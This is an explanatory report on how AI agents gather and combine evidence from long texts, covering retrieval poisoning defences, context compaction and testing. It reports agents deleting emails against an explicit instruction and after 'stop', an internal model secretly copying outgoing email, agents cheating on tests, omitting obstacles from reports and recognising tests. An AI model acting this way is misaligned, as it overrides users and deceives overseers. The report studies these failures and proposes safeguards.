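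In one version of ReliabilityRAG, Shen and colleagues repeatedly sample documents, favouring the reliable ones. With their settings, the top-ranked of 50 documents would appear in only about a fifth of the samples, so a lone true document would probably still lose. Favouring top-ranked documents much more strongly could prevent this, but an attacker would then gain more by reaching the top. Xiang and colleagues consider rankings and dates too easy to manipulate, whereas Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have had decades of practice at resisting manipulation. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a single page that falsely appeared to come from an authority succeeded 14.2% of the time on average, so outward signs of reliability are not enough.

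Excluding a whole class of sources is a cruder option. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that dropping user-written pages, such as Reddit threads, blocked their attack but made the agents' reports worse. A firm can vet its own mailbox more easily because it can often verify that an email came from the supplier, but it would still need to know whether the account manager had the authority to waive the notice period.

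Tracing where a claim came from helps after something has gone wrong. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents a system that traces a wrong answer back to the planted texts that caused it, and *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to narrow this down to the exact characters. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) points out that the 2025 system needs someone to doubt the answer first, and presents a method that does not. The manager has little reason to doubt a "no" that cites the notice clause correctly. These tools also look for text that produced a bad answer, while the problem here is a true sentence that had no effect.

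The agent could instead report the lone claim and say that it has only one source. The closest test is an experiment by Wang and colleagues on 200 questions, each with two valid answers. One answer always had a single supporting document. As the other went from one supporting document to three, accuracy fell by up to 8% when the model read everything in one prompt, but stayed fairly steady with MADAM-RAG, which gives each document its own agent. This seems to protect an answer that has little support. But both answers were true and compatible, whereas the email contradicts the clause. MADAM-RAG also got worse when the researchers added false documents, though it still did better than the other methods. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026), a follow-up in Chinese and English, did worse than a single prompt once the documents no longer contained obvious cues.

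Wang and colleagues suggest that including a false answer may do more harm than leaving out a true one. That is reasonable if the agent has to choose, but the agent could also tell the manager that the contract requires ninety days' notice and that one email from the supplier waives it for this year. The manager could then ring the supplier, which would expose a forgery or confirm a real exception. This takes some of the manager's time, and an attacker could waste more of it by planting many such claims.

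Attack success rates don't show how often a defence discards a true fact that appears in only one source. *GuardRAG* (2026) also measures the share of harmless documents that its filter wrongly removes. That is closer to what the manager needs to know, but most harmless documents repeat information found in others, so losing one rarely changes the answer. It would be more useful to measure how often the filter removes a document that is the only source of a correct answer.

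## Which methods make aggregation more reliable?

Engineers can try to make aggregation more reliable by preparing the text before the model reads it, changing how the model reads, or using an ordinary program to combine what the model picks out. Methods applied before reading mostly require few resources and bring modest gains. Changing how the model reads can greatly improve answers to one kind of question but worsen answers to another. A program that combines the model's selections will include any mistakes in them.

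### Giving short passages more text

If models miss a fact because its text is short, an obvious remedy is to show them more of the surrounding text. Bianchi and colleagues recommend expanding important evidence, based on their results on evidence length. They didn't test expansion as a remedy, and they call their contribution "diagnostic rather than corrective".

The Natural Questions part of their experiment comes close to testing automatic expansion. The small gold text was one sentence, the medium one was its paragraph, and the large one added up to four paragraphs on either side, much as an expansion program would. Accuracy rose with each increase in size. But the researchers expanded only the gold text, not the distractors. A program in actual use can't identify the gold passage in advance, so it has to expand every passage.

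*EAR* (Bora, Alatlı and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers multiple-choice questions from Turkish school textbooks by searching for names and dates from the question and retrieving up to 80 words on each side of a match. A second version expanded every match by adding the longer passage around it and a two-sentence summary of that passage. With three matches per question, the extra text raised the accuracy of all three models by 2.6 to 3.9 points. With eight matches, it lowered the accuracy of Mistral and Gemma by 5.2 points each and raised DeepSeek's by 2.6.

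On 153 questions, these differences amount to four to eight answers, and none of the researchers' comparisons with ordinary passages stayed significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The unexpanded matches already averaged about 140 words, so the experiment provides little evidence about single-sentence facts. The pattern is still plausible, because expanding a few passages adds context, while expanding many may mostly add distractors, as the researchers also guess.

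Expansion is more clearly useful when splitting the text into passages has cut the evidence in two. *SCAR* (2026) reports that, on 160 questions of this kind, always fetching the passages on either side of each match found about 97% of the evidence, using 10.2 passages per question. Fetching neighbours only when they seemed to continue the match found 92.8% with 7.8 passages, and taking the eight best matches found 90.5%. These figures measure only how much evidence the search found, not whether a model then answered correctly.

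### Headings and labels

A passage from the middle of a document often doesn't identify the document. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) tested this problem in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, using questions that identify a research paper only by its first author's surname or by two or three words of its title. A paragraph of results usually contains neither. The account manager's sentence has the same problem because it names neither the supplier nor the product. Adding a heading such as "Email from the supplier about the supply contract" would give the search program something to match.

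*Upgrade the Retriever First* (Mangla, 2026) compared two ways of adding context to passages, using 951 questions about research papers. One adds the headings a document already has, which is free, and the other involves paying a model to write a title, summary and keywords for every passage. With a common search set-up that combines keyword matching with matching by meaning, the model-written text raised the share of evidence found by 5.5 points over the existing headings. The difference was 1.5 points with a stronger search model and 0.4 with a second model re-ranking the results, both small enough to be due to chance. The answers, which a small model wrote from the retrieved text, did not clearly improve.

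Mangla's test searched within one paper at a time, and even the free headings made no detectable difference. Headings probably help most when they distinguish one document from another. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) used meaningless headings as a placebo and found a modest benefit from real ones. Cutting the text at its natural boundaries worked better than adding real headings or context written by a model.

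The methods above change the text used for search. Adding labels to the text given to the answering model is riskier. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) converted ordinary passages into separate facts in JSON (a format for computer records), then added one kind of label at a time. On MuSiQue's multi-step questions, the conversion to JSON, without any labels, lowered GPT-4.1 models' average F1 score from 0.315 to 0.237. Writing the records as plain text with headings avoided between half and all of that loss, depending on the comparison.

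Dates were the only label that clearly helped. Adding the period during which each fact was true raised F1 by 0.220 on questions such as who a sportsman played for in a given year, but records with dates did worse than the original passages on questions that required following events through a paragraph. Confidence scores and notes of conflict between sources did not clearly help on any type of question. The exception in the supply contract holds "for this year only", so a validity date would suit it, as long as the model writing the record didn't miss those words.

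### Which passages, and in what order

Reordering passages takes almost no extra computation. A program sorts them by the search's relevance scores and puts the highest-scoring ones where the model reads most reliably. Position made a large difference for short gold texts in the experiment by Bianchi and colleagues, but they chose each position deliberately. A program has to rely on relevance scores, which could easily rank the ninety-day clause above the email. The best position also varies between models, and for some recent ones position hardly matters.

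Retrieving fewer passages removes distractors and shortens the context, but the gain is slight for recent models when there are few documents. *MUDDLE* (2026) reports that going from two distractor documents to four lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 1.9 points when the distractors were unrelated to the question and by 3.0 points when they were on the same subject, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's score barely changed. Filtering may also help less when passages are longer, as Repantis and colleagues found in a small experiment on removing close matches.

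Leaving out passages risks losing one that the answer needs, and the risk is greater when the evidence is fragmented. Banerjee and colleagues found that similarity search retrieves at least one of the needed passages far more reliably than it retrieves all of them. On questions about news articles that needed two to four facts, they attribute errors more to the search than to how the model reads the passages.

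Splitting a question into steps improves searching only if the steps are good, and the same is true of filtering. Zerhoudi and colleagues raised F1 by 0.152 over a single search when they used sub-questions written by MuSiQue's designers. When the models wrote their own sub-questions, F1 rose only from 0.315 to 0.320.

### Reading piece by piece

A model can also read a long text in pieces and combine the results. In Chain of Agents, one model reads the first piece and hands its notes to a second, which reads the next piece and updates them, and a final model answers from the last set of notes. In LLM×MapReduce, the pieces go to separate readers that don't see one another's work. Each returns the facts it extracted, its reasoning, a provisional answer and a confidence score, and a later step merges these. The separate readers can work at the same time, whereas the chain has to wait for each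 reader in turn but lets later readers know what earlier ones found. (Some of the defences against planted text also read passages separately, for a different reason.)

In MemAgent, a method similar to the chain, one model reads a text segment by segment and rewrites a memory as it goes. *SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 using MemAgent with the same model reading the text directly. On ∞Bench, a collection of very long texts, MemAgent scored 68.1% overall and direct reading scored 65.1%. MemAgent raised the score on maths tasks from 12.9% to 76.6%, but lowered it on questions about ordinary prose from 46.5% to 33.0%. It also used nearly three times as many tokens as direct reading.

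That is roughly what to expect from notes of limited size. They can hold a running maximum or a code number however long the text is, but a model reading a novel has to choose which details to keep before it has read the ending.

### Letting the model write the reading program

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the long text as a variable in a Python program instead of putting it in the model's context. The model starts with only the text's length, its first few words and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code, which might print a page, split the text into lines, or send each group of lines to another model with a question. The code stores the replies in variables, and only a short extract of what it prints returns to the model's context. The run ends when the code sets a variable reserved for the final answer.

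For the delivery log, the code could go through the 400 lines one at a time, ask a cheap model whether each delivery was late, and count the yeses, so the main model wouldn't have to keep a tally.

The test used 50 *OOLONG* questions with contexts of 131,000 tokens. GPT-5 wrote the code, and the smaller GPT-5 mini answered the calls it made. At depth 1, the code can call ordinary models, while at greater depths the models it calls can write code and make their own calls.

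| Method | GPT-5 score | Average cost per question | Qwen3-Coder score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model reads the text itself | 44.0 | $0.14 | 36.0 |
| Code, but no calls to other models | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.5 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | $0.43 | 48.0 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | $1.10 | 26.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | $0.51 | 32.0 |

GPT-5's 12-point gain at depth 1 is equivalent to six more correct answers out of 50, so its exact size is uncertain. The gain was much larger on 20 harder questions that required comparing nearly every pair of items. On these, GPT-5 scored 0.1 by reading, 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3.

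The calls matter because code alone can't judge meaning. Without them, the code has to sort items by keyword, which works badly when the text doesn't state the category. By contrast, on questions that needed only a few documents out of 1,000, GPT-5 scored 88.0 without the calls and 91.3 with them. Most of the benefit on those questions came from keeping the documents outside the context, and an ordinary coding agent that had them in files scored 94.0.

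The method depends on the model programming well. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and at depth 2 so did the models it called. Zhang and colleagues say these errors explain why it scored lower with the method than when it simply read the text. Costs are also unpredictable. The typical run cost less than reading the text directly, but a few runs in which the model struggled to find an answer raised the average on *OOLONG* to about three times the cost of direct reading.

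### Searching the text or reading all of it

SCOUT (by a different Zhang and colleagues) also leaves the document outside the context, but its agent explores the document instead of writing a program to process it. The agent can search for words, skim, or read a section closely. When it finds something useful, it writes a short note with a pointer to the exact place in the text. From time to time, the same model compares the notes with the question and lists what is still missing. It then answers from the notes alone, without seeing the record of its search.

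The table gives results on ∞Bench and on LooGLE-v2, whose questions draw on widely separated parts of a long text. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent.

| Method | LooGLE-v2 | Tokens per question | ∞Bench | Tokens per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reading directly | 42.5% | 101,000 | 65.1% | 97,000 |
| MemAgent with Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% | 302,000 | 68.1% | 264,000 |
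| Claude Code | 63.4% | 25,000 | 72.7% | 19,000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reading directly | 68.5% | 274,000 | 83.9% | 259,000 |
| SCOUT with Sonnet 4.5 | 78.7% | 30,000 | 85.6% | 21,000 |

The 36-point gap between SCOUT and the same model reading directly probably overstates SCOUT's benefit. Sonnet used little more than a third as many tokens as Gemini on the same questions, which suggests it often couldn't read the whole document. The comparison with Gemini is fairer in that respect, but it involves two different models.

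Zhang and colleagues' tests with parts of the design removed are a better guide to it. When the agent answered from its full search history instead of its notes, accuracy on LooGLE-v2 fell from 78.2% to 70.5% at nearly the same cost. Removing the pointers lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 75.5%. Leaving unsuccessful searches out of the material used for the final answer evidently helps, as the research on distractors would predict.

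SCOUT assumes that only a small part of the text matters. The researchers haven't tested it on documents where most of the text matters, so it isn't clear that it would help with the delivery log. It takes longer per question than a single reading, and it starts over for each new question about the same document. Its check for missing information could also pass too early, for example once the notes contain the ninety-day clause.

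In an apparent contradiction, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *SagaScale* that models answered questions better when they read a whole book than when they relied on searches. They wrote 1,124 questions about 103 complete novels and removed any that four leading models could answer from memory. Each model then answered from the three best-matching passages, from up to eight searches of its own, or from the whole book.

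| Model | One search | Up to eight searches | Whole novel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 47.1% | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.7% | 58.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 48.8% | 50.1% | 49.6% |

The agents' tools probably explain most of the disagreement. In *SagaScale* each search returned three passages of 512 tokens, so an agent saw at most about 12,000 tokens of a novel that typically ran to more than 250,000, and it couldn't open the book at a chosen page. SCOUT's agent could read wherever it liked. (The two papers have four authors in common, so a difference in outlook is an unlikely reason.)

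The choice also depends on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19 points higher when it read the whole novel than when it searched. GPT-4.1 mini scored no higher, apparently because it couldn't use the text even though it fit in its window. Models with smaller windows couldn't read the whole novel, and Du and colleagues counted every book that didn't fit as a failure. Among books that did fit, reading everything scored an average of 4.4 points higher than the eight searches. Agents were also less accurate on questions where they searched more often, though those questions were probably harder.

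All of these are 2025 models. The contract file is only 20,000 tokens, so a current model should normally read all of it once the agent finds it.

### Leaving the combining to a program

When an answer depends on many items, the model can fill in a record for each one and leave the counting to ordinary software. For the delivery log, a record might hold an order number, a due date and an arrival date. A database query then counts the rows where the arrival date is later than the due date. *CorpusQA* produced its answer key this way.

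Programs do their part of the work almost perfectly. In *Mergeable Model-Side Aggregation States for Long-Context Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) had two open models, Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, write Python programs for 1,200 counting and comparison questions based on *OOLONG*. Both models got every question right. Qwen wrote an average of 1,260 tokens per question, and Gemma wrote 209.

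In July 2026, Song and colleagues proposed their own method, which doesn't require writing a program each time. It is meant for questions such as how many different users reported an error. Adding the totals from separate pieces of text can't answer that, because 12 users in one piece and 9 in the next make 21 only if nobody appears in both. The method uses a known technique called HyperLogLog, in which a fixed formula turns each user's name into a string of random-looking bits. Some of the bits select one of 2,048 slots, and the slot records the length of the longest run of zeros seen so far at the start of the remaining bits. Long runs are rare, so more long runs across the slots indicate more different names. A repeated name produces the same bits, so it doesn't change the slots.

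To merge two pieces, the program keeps the larger number in each slot, which produces the same state as a single pass over both pieces. The state takes up two kilobytes, however long the text is, but the count is approximate, with a typical error of about 2.3%.

The model then receives the estimate and chooses between two answers, such as "handle immediately" and "continue monitoring". On 174 questions, Gemma chose correctly 99.4% of the time with the estimate and at most 43.1% when it read the full text. Much of the gap arose because 80 of the texts exceeded the 150,000-token limit and counted as failures. On the 94 that fit, Gemma scored 100% with the estimate and 79.8% with the full text. Qwen scored 96.8% with the estimate and 57.4% with the full text, which is only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

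An approximate count is more suitable for estimating how many users appear in a log of a million than for determining whether 20 or 21 deliveries were late. For fewer than about 139 different names, an exact list also takes up less space than an approximate count.

The larger limitation is that the program worked from records already extracted. The *OOLONG* data supplied each item's user and category, an advantage that the models reading the full text did not have. Song and colleagues state that they did not test extraction from prose, but their results show why its accuracy matters. When they replaced the total with a false one that pointed to the other answer, Qwen gave that answer 92.8% of the time and Gemma every time.

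### How small errors distort a count of rare items

Suppose a model reads 1,000 records, of which 30 are true cases of something. Even if it misses only 2% of the true cases and wrongly flags only 2% of the others, the program will report about 49 cases.

With *N* records, *n* true cases, a miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *f*, the expected count is *n*(1 − *m*) + (*N* − *n*)*f*. Here the model finds on average 29.4 of the 30 true cases and adds 19.4 false ones from the other 970 records. False alarms cause most of the error because the false-alarm rate applies to far more records. The total is more than 60% too high even though the program adds correctly.

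Most of the excess disappears if the model, or a person, checks only the flagged records, 49 instead of 1,000. If the second check has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently of the first, the expected figures are:

| | True cases | False alarms | Count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After the first reading | 29.4 | 19.4 | 48.8 |
| After checking the flagged records | 28.8 | 0.4 | 29.2 |

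The check can't recover a case that the first reading missed, because it only covers flagged records, and it may reject a few true cases. The first reading misses only 0.6 of the 30 cases on average, but the chance that it misses at least one is about 45%. Spot checks are a poor way to find missed cases. A random sample of 100 from the roughly 951 unflagged records would include a missed case only about one time in sixteen.

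A second full reading works better, though it doubles the amount of reading. If the two readings err independently, both will miss the same case only 0.04% of the time, and someone can then check the 68 or so records that either reading flagged. In practice, both will miss the same case more often than that, because a model that overlooks an oddly worded record once may well overlook it again.

Another option is to correct the total by calculation. Subtracting the 20 false alarms expected among 1,000 records and dividing by 0.96 turns 48.8 back into 30. But this requires accurate error rates. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, the model would report about 39 cases, and the same correction would give 20. The correction also doesn't identify which records are real cases.

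In the delivery log example, false alarms and misses can cause opposite mistakes. The firm may leave if more than 20 of the 400 deliveries were late. If only 15 were late, the same error rates would produce an expected count of about 22 and a wrong yes, which checking those 22 records would very probably correct. If exactly 21 were late, the chance of missing at least one is about 35%. Once a careful check removes the false alarms, a single miss turns the correct yes into a no.

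### Facts that fall between the pieces

Every method that divides the text can also lose a fact whose parts land in different pieces. Suppose the firm's buyer had asked, "Do the ninety days still apply if we leave in December?" and the account manager had replied, "Not this year." If the text is split between the two messages, one reader sees only the question and another sees only the reply. Each could correctly report that their piece contains no exception.

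Letting the pieces overlap, or fetching the neighbouring passages, solves this when the parts are next to each other, but not when they are far apart, as with the email about late deliveries, the delivery schedule and the warehouse note. A chain of readers can carry the first part forward in its notes, but only if the reader of that part sees a reason to write it down. For example, a reader that reads the warehouse note before the email has no reason to record it.

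Structured records can miss details in a similar way, because someone chooses the columns in advance. A table of contracts with a column for the notice period will hold "ninety days" for this supplier, but if it has no column for temporary exceptions, no query can find them. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to any index or summary built before the question is known, since later steps can't recover a detail that it left out.

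Trying every combination of pieces is possible in principle, and recursive language models did well on questions about pairs of items. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Splitting the contract file into 500-token pieces would give 40 pieces, 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. For a text of that size, it makes more sense to avoid the problem by giving the model the whole file and using a program only for the count.

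## What should be checked before an agent acts on what it has gathered?

An agent that misses the account manager's email is in much the same position as one whose files never contained it. Either way, the contract supports a clear answer, and nothing in that answer shows that a sentence in the email would have changed it. A manager who has only asked a question can still call the supplier, but an agent that can send email may already have given ninety days' notice and committed the firm to three more months of deliveries.

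Many facts that should stop or change an action are short. An exception to a contract, a safety warning, or a limit on what an employee may sign can fit in one sentence. For example, a hospital agent might prepare a prescription from a 60-page record in which one line reads "penicillin: throat swelling, 2011". If the agent orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, the order will look just like a correct one for a patient with no allergies.

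### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent running on OpenClaw software to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. Willison reproduces her instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to." According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails anyway. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer to kill its processes.

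Yue's explanation was that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported the same account in Fortune, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* also attributes it to her. Her account is first-hand and she knows the subject, but it is not an independent analysis of the logs. She had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and wrote that she might have missed something. A lost instruction also doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she wrote "Stop don't do anything" while it was deleting.

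An experiment supports her explanation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and a similar instruction to wait. They compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise any deletions. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails afterwards in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the instruction (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%).

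Agents can also fail after compaction when the summary is accurate. KIberblick's *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (2026) describes an OpenAI report on an internal research model that was writing a document about health and fitness. After compaction, the summary still described that task correctly, but the agent looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. It eventually wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outside address. This happened in a training run, and the scripts never ran. Better record-keeping would probably not have prevented the failure.

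### Which instructions compaction loses

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed kept 81% of them. They lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building by looking at its files, but the files don't show which of them it was told not to touch.

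Losses also accumulate over repeated compactions, because the model writes each summary from the previous one. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, an average of 0.92 rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 by the tenth, even though the model had been told to include constraints in its summaries. Averaged over all compactions, the number of missing rules was 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

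The agents that cheated began before the first compaction, so lost rules did not explain their cheating. But the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed with how often the researchers compacted the context, so a firm that tracks only whether its agents finish their work could miss the loss of its rules.

Wang and colleagues found far heavier losses, with summaries keeping only 17% of instructions on average. They inserted the same 15 instructions into existing conversations, and most of their summaries came from small open models or simple methods that kept almost nothing. They also tested constraints already present in coding tasks, and no method kept more than 28.6% of those. The loss rate evidently depends heavily on which model writes the summary and what the instruction is about.

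*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found that GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Across seven models, none broke a rule while the full context was available, but after compaction they did so in 30% of runs. Compaction raised violations of company-specific rules by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms, which models tend to follow without a reminder. After compaction, an agent might therefore still refuse to reveal a customer's social security number but forward a contract to someone outside the firm.

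Newer models may do better. OpenAI, the developer of GPT-6 Astra, says the model is less likely than its predecessors to lose earlier constraints when a user redirects a task.

### Guessing, declining and leaving things out

A model that lacks a fact may make one up. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a long role-playing game in which Claude Opus 5.5 lost several recent events after compaction and filled in one of them with a wrong guess. Little was at stake in the game, but a guessed delivery date in the contract file would sound just as plausible.

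Declining to answer is usually safer, but a model that declines too readily also rejects questions it could answer from its documents, as GPT-5 mini did when given a stricter prompt.

An agent can also run into a problem and not mention it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to report obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour under "Blocker Deception". The company says instructions it added to its coding agent substantially reduce the omissions. In the contract example, the mailbox search might return an error, and the agent might then report only that it found no exception. The manager would reasonably assume that the agent had checked.

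### A test with planted facts

Yue's workflow had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but that inbox was evidently too small to trigger compaction, so the trial never reproduced the conditions in which the agent failed. A useful test needs to include as much material as the agent will handle in the real job.

To run one, a firm can take finished tasks for which someone knows the right action, and give the agent simulated tools so that no real email goes out. The tester then prepares several versions of each task that differ only in the decisive fact. For the contract, they could look like this:

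| Version | What the files contain | Right action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence | The waiver as a single sentence in a long email thread | End the contract now |
| Paragraph | The same waiver, explained and repeated over a paragraph | End the contract now |
| Different position | The one-sentence version, in an early or a late search result | End the contract now |
| Split | A waiver that depends on a late delivery, with the dates in two other files | End the contract now |
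| No waiver | The same thread without the sentence | Give ninety days' notice |
| Mailbox unavailable | An error message instead of the thread | Do nothing and report the error |

The paragraph should repeat or explain the waiver without adding conditions, since extra conditions would make the task harder in a different way. Some runs should also force a compaction after the agent reads the email but before it acts.

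The planted sentence has to look as if it belongs in the thread, or the agent may find it as easily as models found the sentence about a sandwich among Paul Graham's essays. Realism also matters because some models recognise tests, and a model that knows it is being tested may take more care than it would in real work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did.

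The tester should score the action separately from the answer. An agent could tell the manager about the waiver and still send the ninety-day notice, or end the contract for a reason it had invented. A program can check the action from the log of tool calls. The same log shows whether the search returned the email and whether the agent opened it, and the saved summaries show whether the waiver was still included after compaction. If the agent opened the email but the summary left out the waiver, a better search tool won't fix the problem.

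The version without the waiver is essential, because an agent that always ended the contract would get a perfect score on the first four. Requests for help also need a separate count, because an agent that refers every question to the manager will never send a wrong letter but will save the manager little work.

### How many trials are enough?

If the agent misses the fact in a proportion *p* of cases and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a miss rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no misses in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

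If a test has no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a miss. One miss in 300 trials raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%, and three misses raise it to about 2.6%. Small tests provide little evidence about rare failures, since an agent that misses 1% of such facts has a 61% chance of getting through 50 trials without a miss.

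Repeated runs of the same few tasks aren't independent trials. If a tester ran ten tasks 30 times each, and each task came out the same way every time, the 300 runs would amount to ten trials, and the upper limit would be 26% instead of 1%. The 100 inbox sessions in Wang and colleagues' experiment, for example, came from 20 random seeds combined with five follow-up messages, so they carry less information than 100 separate inboxes would.

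The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If a tester divides 300 trials equally among the four versions that contain the waiver, each version gets 75, and with no misses the limit for any one version is about 3.9%. A new model, a different harness or much longer files would require a new test.

Trials without the waiver deserve as much effort as trials with it. Most real tasks contain no such exception, so even a low rate of false alarms can cause more mistakes than misses do.

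### Keeping limits out of the summary

The easiest way to protect a standing rule is to keep it where compaction can't remove it. Chen gave agents the same company rules in several ways. Compaction caused no extra violations when a rule was in the system message, a set of instructions that the software preserves. It raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user instruction and by 45 when it was an entry in the agent's memory. After the incident with Yue's inbox, OpenClaw replied that it had saved her rule to memory. That may not help much unless the software reloads the entry after every compaction.

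Chen's remedy is to copy the rules back into the context each time, which adds about 47 tokens. Agents then broke no rules in 270 runs, but the runs covered only nine kinds of task.

Users also add rules as they go. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and keep a separate list of any rules in it. The software attached this list to every summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, the share of responses that followed the rules rose from about 54%, little better than chance, to between 93% and 96%. The extra reading took at most 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

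The list would not have preserved the account manager's sentence, because it draws only on the user's messages and the email reaches the agent as a search result. Facts like this need a separate record, such as notes that quote the text and cite its source.

Compacting earlier might help as well. In one set of agent conversations, summaries kept about 90% of instructions when the context was 10,000 tokens, and fewer as it grew. But compacting earlier also means compacting more often, and each compaction can lose something. Wang and colleagues did not measure the net effect over a whole session.

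An agent may break a rule even when the rule is in plain view. After compaction, Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction to wait, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Software can enforce such a rule more reliably, for example with an email tool that blocks deletions until a person has approved the list. However, someone has to turn each rule into a precise permission. That is simple for "no email to addresses outside the company", but much harder for "don't send anything the supplier could read as a commitment". A rule that is too broad will also block legitimate work.

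### Showing what the agent read

A list of sources would let the manager distinguish "there is no exception" from "I found no exception in the files I opened". Software should compile it from the log of tool calls, because a model may leave out problems it ran into. The list might show that the agent read the contract and both amendments in full, saw only an excerpt of the email thread, and got an error from the mail archive. On big tasks the list gets too long to read, so the failed and partly read sources should come first. It also shows only that the text was in the context, not that it affected the answer.

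If the agent has to quote the source line behind each claim, a program can check that the line exists. This catches invented exceptions but not missed ones, since the agent can support its wrong "no" with an accurate quotation of the ninety-day clause. A line quoted from a planted email would also pass the check.

Asking the model a direct question may be a better way to recover a fact it missed. In Liu and Liu's experiment with company reports, a model could state a risk correctly when asked about it, even in contexts so long that the risk no longer affected its recommendation. Before sending a notice letter, the software could therefore ask the model whether anything in the supplier's emails changes the notice period. Each question requires another call to the model, and someone has to think of the right questions in advance. Nobody seems to have tested whether this improves an agent's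 actions.

### Approval and undo

Some mistakes do little harm if the firm can reverse them. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* covers a case from November 2026 in which Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that the professor, William Baude, recovered the files only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions where the agent couldn't reach them. The agent blamed its own carelessness, which is weak evidence of the actual cause, but nobody needed to know the cause to restore the files.

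The same approach suits email. An agent can move messages to a folder that only a person can empty, and hold outgoing letters for an hour before sending them. The firm also needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the agent reading a message, such as a button that cuts off its access to the mailbox. The main drawbacks are the extra storage and the delay.

A letter ending a contract is hard to take back once the supplier has read it, so a person should approve it first. Yue had asked for this kind of approval, but only in an instruction to the model, and the software didn't enforce it. Approval takes time, and people who have to approve everything may stop reading what they approve. One consultant told Goldman that most people either trust agents too much or check every output until the agent seems to create work instead of saving it. Limiting approval to actions the firm can't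 undo keeps the number of requests down.

The manager also needs to see more than the agent's summary before approving the request. If the agent missed the waiver, its summary will make ninety days' notice look like the obvious choice, and the manager will probably approve it. A request that shows the draft letter, the clause it relies on and the email thread the agent never opened gives the manager a reason to check the thread.
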